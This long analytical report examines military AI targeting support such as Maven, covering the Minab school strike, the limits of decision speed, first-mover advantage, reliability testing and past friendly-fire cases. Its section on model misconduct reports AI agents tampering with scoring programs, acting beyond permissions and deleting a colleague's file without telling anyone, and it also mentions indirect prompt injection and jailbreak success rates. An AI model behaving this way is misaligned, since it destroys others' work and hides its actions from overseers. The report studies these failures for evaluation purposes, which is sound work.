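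Central Command kept the report. Cohen adds in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years. That may be true, but Cohen's sources say Central Command also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. Commanders still planning strikes on Iran might have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

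The senators asked for the full report by 20 July and didn't get it. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed its account to officials involved in the investigation. The phrase in its title fits the other reporting, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and a poor sole source for the Pentagon's conclusions. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

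### What part AI played

The Pentagon has confirmed that it used Maven throughout the campaign, but has not said what the software did with the Minab site. Maven may have displayed the compound, ranked it, matched it to a missile or done none of these. Even if it did all three, a person could have put the site on the target list years earlier.

The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. If Maven did this for every target, it did so for the school. But a former senior defence official told the newspaper he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, since the US had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the school ended up on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".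 This goes further than other accounts of the preliminary findings, and Klare also calls AI's role unclear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

None of the reports identifies the platform that displayed the warnings about old data. If it was Maven, its users went ahead despite a correct warning, which would be nearly the opposite of automation bias. If the warnings were in an older database and Maven dropped them when it imported the records, the software would have made a bad list look more reliable than it was. The Pentagon's logs could show which happened.

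### Human error, haste or disconnected software

The best-supported explanation is that people failed to maintain a database and then failed to check it. The analyst's note, the uncorrected entry and the outdated coordinates all support this, and several news organisations reported them from different sources. The problem also predates the current software, since some American target data was 10 or 20 years old during the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes this case most directly and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. That last claim is too strong, because software that ranks targets from a database will repeat the database's errors unless it also checks the entries against another source.

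Haste probably made the mistake more likely. CNN's sources said so, and three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the campaign's speed and scale. The haste came from the number of targets commanders wanted ready for the opening of the war, and had little to do with software producing answers in seconds. The US spent weeks preparing the attack, as the senators pointed out, and the school had been separate from the base for a decade.

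A hypothetical example shows how doubling a target list can more than double the number of wrong strikes. Suppose one old record in 200 is wrong, and staff have time to re-check 500 records before the war and would catch 80 percent of the errors in them. A list of 500 targets would start with an average of 2.5 errors and end with 0.5. A list of 1,000 would end with 3, because the second 500 records would go unchecked and add another 2.5 errors. The expected number of wrong strikes would therefore rise sixfold. If Maven lets a force strike twice as many targets and nobody doubles the checking, the software contributes to the harm even if it makes no errors itself.

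There is a shortage of people to do that checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the legal argument that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. With weeks to prepare and warnings on the screen, it is difficult to see why checking the site again would not have been feasible.

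Better-connected software might have prevented the strike. The analyst had already recorded that the building was a school, and Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings would have found it. He also reports that reviewers look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images if they notice something odd. It would make more sense to run that comparison on every target automatically, along with a search of public maps for schools and hospitals.

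Such checks needn't slow a campaign much. If they flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, and each flag took a team two hours to resolve, 20 teams would finish in five hours. The flags would also be more useful than a general warning about old data, which appears so often when many records are old that staff learn to click past it. A flag that reads "This building may be a school" gives them a specific reason to stop. But commanders were able to bypass the existing warnings, and linking more databases wouldn't change that unless the software kept each flagged target off the strike list until somebody had checked it.

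## What being first is supposed to gain

Checking a flagged target takes time that armed forces are reluctant to give up, because they expect faster decisions to win battles. The same expectation drives the race to field decision support. Advocates also believe that whoever starts first will keep the advantage. Speed clearly helps in missile defence, but it helps less in many other kinds of fighting, and there is little evidence that an early start produces a lasting lead.

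### The case for decision advantage

If a rocket launcher drives off after ten minutes, artillery that needs eight minutes to respond can destroy it, but artillery that needs twelve will miss it. Followers of John Boyd call this getting inside the opponent's decision cycle. The effect can build up over a longer battle. If one commander needs six hours to react and the other needs two, the faster side has acted three times by the time the slower side's orders go out. Those orders send units to places where they are no longer useful, and correcting them takes more time.

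A defender gains in the same way when it has only a minute to stop an attack. Advocates also expect headquarters to need fewer staff. A headquarters that can do a job with 20 people instead of 2,000 can use the others elsewhere and is easier to hide and move.

Advocates say it matters who gets the software first because people who use a system find its faults, and their work produces data for improving it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data makes the AI tools more useful, better tools make the data easier to explore, and users then want to connect more sources.

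*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers and soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps worked in 90-day rounds timed to military exercises, with company engineers sitting beside the users. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made the algorithms less accurate, the developers could fix the problem quickly. A rival that started two years later would have missed about eight of these rounds.

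Some advocates go much further. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, Annett expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to "prove to be decisive". Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* urges the US to use its first-mover advantage before adversaries do, though Scale sells this kind of software and so has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The Department of War's January strategy memo (2026) lists two decades of combat data "that no other military can replicate" among America's strengths.

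White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, calls the case for racing familiar and worries about its consequences. White thinks AI is flattening Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action, which leaves commanders open to deception. This is a fair reading of Boyd, since the straight line leaves out orienting, and speed does not help a commander who is acting on a false picture.

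### Twenty people and two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps provides the best-known evidence that decision support saves labour. Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which dealt with targets that might soon move. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

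Her team interviewed people involved in the project between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The exercises cover the whole process, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds. But her brief is about how the corps and its suppliers built the system, and she deliberately leaves out operational details. She doesn't specify whether the corps matched the 2003 cell in targets per hour, time per target or something else. She also gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether 20 people with Maven chose targets as accurately as the larger staff had. And the corps was firing at practice targets, with no enemy trying to destroy its headquarters.

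The headcounts may not be comparable either. At least 21 software companies helped to build the corps' version of Maven, and other people labelled images and maintained the data feeds. If the 2003 figure includes supporting staff and the newer one covers only the people in the room, the reduction in staff is smaller than a hundredfold. Adding a hypothetical 300 outside supporters to the newer figure would make the ratio about six to one, which would still be a very good result.

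It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. The soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and they benefited from having satellite images, target lists and firing requests in one place. Ordinary software for connecting data might have produced much of the gain.

Tech Brew later stretched the comparison to cover the war with Iran, writing that AI "apparently" helped reduce the work of 2,000 analysts to about 20 people. Nobody has published a headcount for that campaign, but it struck more than 1,000 targets on its first day, and choosing them almost certainly took more than 20 people.

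Army leaders now hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If a cell of 20 people made all of these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### What speeding up one step saves

Saving labour is different from saving time. When software speeds up one step in a sequence, the other steps take as long as before:

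new time = old time − t × (1 − 1/k)

Here t is the time the step takes now, and k is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

A hypothetical strike takes 120 minutes: 40 to find and verify the target, 16 to plan, 4 to approve, and 60 to move into position and strike. If software cut the planning to eight seconds, roughly the improvement the Air Force reported from its DASH-2 experiment, planning would be 120 times faster. The formula gives a saving of 16 × (1 − 1/120), or just under 16 minutes, so the whole strike would take about 104 minutes, about 13 percent less.

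| Change | New total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning takes 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes | 104 minutes | 13% |
| Nobody has to approve the strike | 116 minutes | 3% |
| Finding and verifying takes 10 minutes instead of 40 | 90 minutes | 25% |
| Moving and striking takes 30 minutes instead of 60 | 90 minutes | 25% |
| Finding, planning and approving take no time at all | 60 minutes | 50% |

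Faster planning would save at most another eight seconds. Stationing aircraft closer to the front, so that they arrive in half the time, would save nearly twice as much as the planning software does. Removing human approval would save very little and take away the last chance to catch a mistake. The force could use ten of the minutes it saved on planning to check the target again and still strike sooner than it used to.

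A 13 percent saving can still decide whether a strike succeeds. In this example, the old process takes 120 minutes and the new one takes 104, so the faster planning matters only for launchers that stay in place for between 104 and 120 minutes. A launcher that stays for 110 minutes would be hit only with the new process, while either process would catch one that stays for three hours and miss one that leaves after ten minutes. The software's value to a commander therefore depends on how long the enemy's launchers usually stay in place.

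Missile defence is the clearest case where deciding takes up much of the available time. A cruise missile first seen 20 kilometres away, as in the earlier example, leaves the crew 67 seconds. Suppose the crew needs 8 seconds to establish the missile's track, 30 to work out which battery should fire and 5 to approve the shot, and the interceptor needs 20 to launch and reach the missile. That totals 63 seconds, so the crew gets one shot with 4 seconds to spare.

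If software cuts the 30-second step to 3, the interceptor arrives after 36 seconds, 43 percent sooner. If it misses, the crew can take 5 seconds to confirm the miss and 20 more to get a second interceptor to the missile, which arrives after 61 seconds. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, as in the earlier air-defence example, the second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile to 91 percent.

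Armed forces understood the value of speed long ago. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech recalls that speed was the justification for automating President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s project to shoot down ballistic missiles that never became an operational system. In The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), he points out that Israel's Iron Dome, like Patriot, has long had a fully automatic mode. Speed is therefore most valuable in missile defence, where several countries already have fast automation that newer software would have to improve on.

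### When shells and aircraft set the pace

Faster targeting can move the delay somewhere else. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply. Suppose trucks bring a brigade 600 shells a day and each target takes ten, so the brigade can hit at most 60 targets a day. If software raises the number of targets its staff can process from 40 to 400 a day, the number the brigade hits rises only from 40 to 60.

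To resupply units, planners forecast how many shells each will need, find out what it has left, write an order and plan the delivery. Units report their stocks and their expected needs for up to the next 72 hours, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could estimate demand directly. With better stock data, it could also keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. The right shells would then reach the right battery more often. But trucks would still have to drive there, and the software could not make up for a shortage of manufactured shells.

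Lindsay explains this with a comparison from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter and jam. Software that makes targets easier to find similarly increases the need for everything that goes with them, including shells, trucks, crews and people who can check whether a building is a school. A military that buys only the software gets much less from it than one that also pays for the rest.

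Air campaigns have more to gain from faster planning, because so much of the 72-hour cycle is office work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut the time it takes to assign aircraft to missions from 12–18 hours to a few hours. Writing the Air Tasking Order now takes six hours, and they expect it to take only as long as people need to review it. If assignment fell from 15 hours to 3 and writing from 6 hours to 1, the cycle would shrink by 17 hours, to 55, provided each step could start as soon as the previous one ended.

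Commanders spend the first 12 hours of the cycle settling their objectives, and the order goes out 12 hours before the flying starts, presumably so that crews can prepare. Even if software did everything in between instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours. Cutting the cycle by two thirds would be a real achievement, but cutting it further would mean changing how commanders set objectives and how squadrons get ready. The two researchers similarly warn that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless the military also changes who decides, who checks and who oversees the work.

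Hitting targets faster also doesn't guarantee that a country achieves what it went to war for. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) notes that Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the conflict, despite more than 13,000 American strikes. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. In June the Iranian government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. The campaign might have gone worse without Maven, so these outcomes don't prove that the software failed. But the number of targets struck, which officials and journalists quote most often, is a poor measure of whether the speed was worth having.

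### When an early lead lasts

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias with Lauren Kahn, also developed a theory of how military innovations spread. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises his book on it. To adopt an innovation, a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz calls this adoption capacity.

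*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. Costs are highest when the hardware is expensive and has no civilian market. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a military considers its main task or threatens its most powerful group, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. The first user's lead lasts if the innovation is expensive and disruptive, because few rivals can follow, but it soon disappears if rivals can adopt the innovation cheaply and without changing their habits.

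| Innovation | Who was first | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier | Britain, in 1918 | The US and Japan overtook it | The Royal Navy wanted the planes mainly as spotters for its battleships |
| Carriers as mobile airfields | The US and Japan | The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed | Ships and aircraft are very hard to coordinate |
| Railways, rifles and telegraph used together | Prussia | Other armies reorganised and caught up | They already had the same equipment |
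| Electronic countermeasures in combat | Russia, in 1904 | Russia couldn't fully exploit them | Its electrical industry was weak |
| Stealth | The US | It kept a major lead | The technology is costly, complex and purely military |
| Precision-guided weapons | The US | It had a major lead, but the weapons have now spread widely | Fifty years have passed, and manufacturing has become easier |

The Russian case comes from *Engines of Power*, which compares AI with the military use of electricity. Horowitz describes the spread of precision weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*.

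These cases give the advocates some support. America's leads in stealth and precision weapons were useful, and even a temporary lead may last long enough to win a war. But Britain's experience with the aircraft carrier should worry the advocates. The Royal Navy invented the carrier, but because it was the world's best at using battleships, it saw the carrier as a way to improve battleships. Horowitz warned in 2018 that the US could repeat this mistake with AI. One example would be using software to produce the same 72-hour air plan with fewer people, without asking whether the plan still needs to look like that.

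A first user can also lose its advantage without anyone overtaking it. The machine gun helped attackers while only they had it. Once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, they ended up in the trench stalemate of the First World War.

In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2018), Horowitz considers two possible futures for AI. It would spread quickly if militaries could adapt civilian technology, but the leaders would stay ahead if militaries needed their own specialised research or very expensive computers. He leans towards the first outcome and expects AI's wide range of uses to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

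He also saw Project Maven as easy, by military standards, to adopt, because software that processes drone video doesn't threaten any high-status job. That seems right for video analysis, although Probasco's interviews suggest that adoption became harder later. The project's move from intelligence work to artillery caused friction between the two communities, partly over money. Anything that makes such software easy for the US to adopt is also likely to make it easier for others.

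Countries that field these systems later may even benefit more from needing fewer staff. Horowitz notes that rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit enough people. Replacing some headquarters staff with software would help them more than a military that could fill those posts anyway.

### What rivals can copy

The language models in these systems are probably the easiest part to replace. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models to the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026. A rival's army couldn't necessarily buy from these companies, but an ability that eight suppliers can offer isn't rare. NATO and Poland have also bought versions of Maven, so the US no longer has the platform to itself, though this doesn't help America's opponents.

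A lack of computing power may slow some followers down. Horowitz notes that training an advanced model takes a great deal of hardware but running it takes far less, so a country that can't train one could still use someone else's. The US has also tried to limit China's access to advanced chips. But an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a recent policy change has significantly eroded the American lead in computing. It adds that China has more than twice as much installed electricity generation as the US, which will matter as each generation of AI needs more power.

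Connecting a model to military systems is harder to copy. According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said adding models to classified networks takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. The people who use the system matter even more. In The Conversation, Lindsay credits America's use of AI in Iran and Venezuela to decades of trial and error in collecting intelligence, analysing targets, coordinating forces and assessing damage. He argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and that AI makes people more important in war.

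The experience of US military staff is the best reason to expect the US to stay ahead for some time. It is a weaker reason to hurry, because most of that experience dates from before Maven and would remain if the Pentagon fielded its next system a year later. It also suggests that a rival would need capable staff as well as good software to catch up, but might do so quickly if it already had the staff.

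Lindsay was more sceptical in 2023, joking that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. The software has since become a routine part of American operations, but his underlying argument has held up better than that prediction. Commercial AI does well where companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and rules that everyone follows, whereas wars are rare and the enemy hides or falsifies information.

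That argument makes it less likely that America's old combat data will keep it ahead. Other countries may well be unable to replicate two decades of drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan, but the footage is of limited use against a different enemy, as Maven's poor start in Ukraine showed. Ukraine's own training images come from the battlefield it is fighting on, and starting earlier elsewhere wouldn't have produced them.

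The rate of improvement can also matter more than the starting date. Suppose one military starts two years early but updates its software once a year, while its rival updates every 90 days. If every update brings the same improvement, then nine months after starting, the rival will have made three updates to the leader's two and will be ahead. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College in 2026, similarly warns that if adversaries field systems and develop countermeasures faster, the US will enter wars with "shrinking windows of superiority" that erode as the fighting continues.

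Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, rather than on who fields the most advanced system first. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a military gives a tenth of its headquarters a tool that doubles their output, its total output rises by 10 percent. If a rival later gives 60 percent of its headquarters a tool with half the benefit, its total output rises by 30 percent. This assumes that every headquarters contributes equally, but a few that handle the most urgent targets could matter far more than the rest.

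Every combatant command uses Maven, so adoption in the US has spread beyond the "handful of early-adopter offices" that Kane and Chaudhry feared. Still, its roughly 100,000 users are only about 3 percent of the three million military and civilian personnel that the Department of War counts. Most of the rest don't need a targeting platform, but planners can't move much faster until depots and squadrons share their data with Maven.

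## What it takes to show that a system is reliable

A military gains from fielding decision support early only if the advice is good enough to act on. Test and evaluation is the formal process of checking whether a system works, before and after it reaches a headquarters. Ruling out rare but serious mistakes takes thousands of trials, and testers have to repeat much of that work whenever a supplier replaces the model.

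### What reliability means for an adviser

A reliable system is right often enough for the job and gives the same answer when two officers ask the same question in different words. Its confidence matches its record, so about 90 percent of the objects it labels "90 percent likely to be a launcher" are launchers. It also has to meet these standards in snow, in a new region and against an enemy trying to fool it. A system can meet one standard and fail another, as when a program always recommends the nearest battery and is therefore consistent but often wrong.

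Armed forces tend to neglect whether a system's confidence matches its record, although this affects how people use the system. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields, concludes that software that doesn't convey its uncertainty encourages both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which can set in after a single mistake.

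Language models have a poor record on reliability. On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models invented answers up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that don't exist. That result is old, but the test would be easy to repeat with military questions. An officer could ask for the strength of an enemy brigade that doesn't exist and see whether the software invents a figure.

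### Why an average hides the worst errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in a test. In 980 cases, the target is a military vehicle in open country, and the system is always right. In the other 20, the target is next to a school or hospital, and the system is wrong ten times. Its overall accuracy is 99 percent, but it is wrong in half the cases where a mistake would kill the most civilians.

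Real models have scores this uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models perceive images, found that the models counted objects correctly only 4.6 to 27.5 percent of the time, even as overall scores rose from one model to the next. Headquarters staff who want to know how many launchers are in a photograph need a model's counting score.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Choosing the second-best battery may lose a few minutes, while mistaking a school for a barracks can kill a hundred children. Testers therefore need a separate limit on how often each type of error can occur, and the limit for the worst types has to be very low.

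### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean run, and by convention they stop where the chance of one drops to 5 percent. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than 3 percent of the time. Establishing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

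One failure in 1,000 is not a strict standard for targeting. At the pace of the Iran campaign's first day, a system that met it could still have caused a wrong strike within 24 hours. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

Any failure during the test raises the number:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | Trials a day, over 30 days |
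|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 158 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 210 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 350 |

Good systems can easily fail the clean-run test. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At once in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. The test also becomes too easy to pass if developers may repeat it. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of a clean run each time, and about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts. Testers should therefore report every attempt.

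The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make 100 versions of each by changing the place names and the time of day. If the system handles one version well, it will probably handle the others too, so the 3,000 trials provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. With a correlation of even 0.1 between versions, they are equivalent to about 275 independent trials (3,000 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1). The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.1 percent, eleven times too high.

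The formula fails altogether against an enemy who chooses the cases. Testers who sample at random may never come across the one kind of decoy that works, but an opponent will look for it and then use it everywhere. Some of the best figures on persistent attacks come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one set of results from the company's public competitions, people trying to make AI models break their rules succeeded in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one success. Armed forces need a separate team whose job is to fool the system, and they shouldn't average that team's results with those of the ordinary trials.

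### Retesting every new model

The Pentagon wants new frontier models in use within 30 days of their release. If the model behind a platform changes every 30 days and each version needs 3,000 clean trials, testers who score 100 trials a day will finish on the day the next model arrives. To finish in ten days and leave twenty for using the tested model, they would have to score 300 a day.

If a specialist needs 20 minutes to score a recommendation, scoring 3,000 takes 1,000 hours, or a month's work for about six people. The cost of that work is tiny next to the $1.5 billion budget request for Maven Smart System. Writing thousands of realistic cases with known answers and keeping them from the developers would be harder.

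Testers can save some of this effort by reusing earlier results. Replacing the language model doesn't change the software that converts map coordinates or the solver that ranks the weapons, so the old results for those parts still hold. This is another reason to use a conventional solver for the ranking. Testers must still retest the connections between the parts, because a new model might write coordinates in a format that the solver misreads.

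Testers can also save work by running the new model on cases they have already scored and keeping the old score wherever it makes the same recommendation as the previous model. If the new model gives a different answer in 300 of 3,000 cases, specialists have to score only those 300. But this saves no work on new cases, and developers may gradually tune their models to the old ones.

Counting the old model's trials as evidence about the new one is riskier. If testers counted each old trial as half a new one, 3,000 clean trials of the old model would count as 1,500, and testers would need only 1,500 trials of the new one, or 50 a day. But that one-half weight is a guess about how similar the two models are, and recent tests suggest it could be badly wrong.

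### How consistent the newest general models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models, tested in the second half of 2026, were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants.

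Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is correct 97 percent of the time, four independent answers will all be correct only 89 percent of the time. Headquarters staff ask similar questions all day, so a model that seemed flawless in a demonstration will make mistakes within a shift.

The results also suggest that software could catch some errors simply by putting the same question to the model several times and warning the officer when the answers differ. The five best models answered every family correctly at least once, so their errors were mostly lapses. Repeating the question wouldn't help when a model is wrong every time, and a different model may not help either. Before its latest update, *HumanSightBench* contained 461 images and questions, 16 percent of the total, that all eight models got wrong in all three runs.

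Problems with pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This weakness matters most if an officer asks a language model to interpret an image directly instead of relying on Maven's specialised detectors.

### How much misconduct varies between models

AI agents sometimes cheat to complete a task by tampering with the program that scores them or by doing something they have no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using, without reporting it. Similarly, a military agent might meet a deadline for a target list by skipping the check against the no-strike list.

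Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now supplies Grok, all work with the Pentagon, and their models have some of the highest and lowest misconduct rates in the table. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which versions it runs, but switching suppliers could multiply the rate of misconduct many times over without changing the officer's screen. The rate can also change between versions from the same supplier. Anthropic's fell by more than two thirds from one version of Opus to the next, and a later update could raise it again.

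Which model is best also depends on the danger being considered. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. An enemy could try this against a platform that takes in social media posts. On *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra was worse at perceiving colours than Qwen-3.8-Max, a weaker model overall. A new model with a higher overall score may therefore be worse than the old one at the task a headquarters uses it for.

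These tests are weak evidence about military work. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in a way that looked absurd, so their results don't show how often models fail on typical questions. Gray Swan tested agents on ordinary computer tasks. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is also wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so some of the differences near the top of the ranking may be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

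Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they wouldn't have had in real use. The same could happen if the Pentagon tested an agent on an old exercise and left the report of the outcome in the data store.

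A cheating rate of 50 percent on office tasks is a good reason not to use a model for targeting until someone has tested it on military tasks, but a low rate on office tasks isn't enough to qualify a model for that use.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Testing the software alone can miss the failures that matter most. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Yet the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and collected accurate data, according to Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement of the official inquiry (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). Crowe added that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, which contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account that it had correctly identified the airliner.

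The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. A crew member queried the plane's transponder, a device that answers with an identifying code, and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft near the runway, because the system didn't follow the airliner and kept querying the same patch of sky until somebody moved the setting by hand. The crew labelled the plane an F-14, although one officer suggested that it might be commercial.

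The airliner was within 15 miles and climbing when a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. About 20 to 30 seconds later, the captain decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

Much of this was a failure of the interface. The large screen used by the captain and his senior staff did not directly show whether a plane was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended considering an indicator for this, and thought the captain needed some way to separate vital information from the rest. There were also failures of training and command. Crowe wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just before firing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy also planned psychological tests to assess whether Aegis operators were ready for combat.

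Crowe's finding that none of the mistakes had been critical is too generous, because he considered them one at a time. An attacker could, as he noted, use a civilian code or fly along a civilian route. But a plane climbing within a civilian air corridor and sending only a civilian code would have looked much less threatening than the diving F-14 the captain heard about.

The case also shows the value of recorded data. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with the inquiry's findings. Crowe said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, but the inquiry found it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475.

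### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The software was partly at fault. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that classification covered missiles from all over the world, so they were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.

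The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained mainly for generic threats rather than for spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had limited information about the other aircraft in the area. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

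| Type of failure | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | None found | Criteria for recognising a missile were too broad |
| Interface | No direct sign of climb or descent; transponder query didn't follow the plane | The display showed an incoming missile and little of the wider air picture |
| Training | The crew misread the altitude under stress | The crew had practised generic threats, not false alarms |
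| Command | No senior officer confirmed the altitude report | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters |

Each type of failure in the table needs a different remedy. Better criteria would probably have saved the Tornado but not the airliner. More accurate radar wouldn't have helped in either case. Testers can find all four types only if they test the software together with its crew, under time pressure and with some of the equipment missing.

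In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted how many opportunities there had been for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely fault could kill someone. The board also found that Patriot had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. No practical number of trials before the war would have ruled out a one-in-a-million error, so safety depended on the crew knowing when to doubt the display.

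### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding lets a military collect realistic evidence while limiting the harm from mistakes. In the first stage, called shadow use, the software receives live data and makes recommendations that the officers making the decisions don't see. Evaluators later compare its advice with what the staff did and with what turned out to be true.

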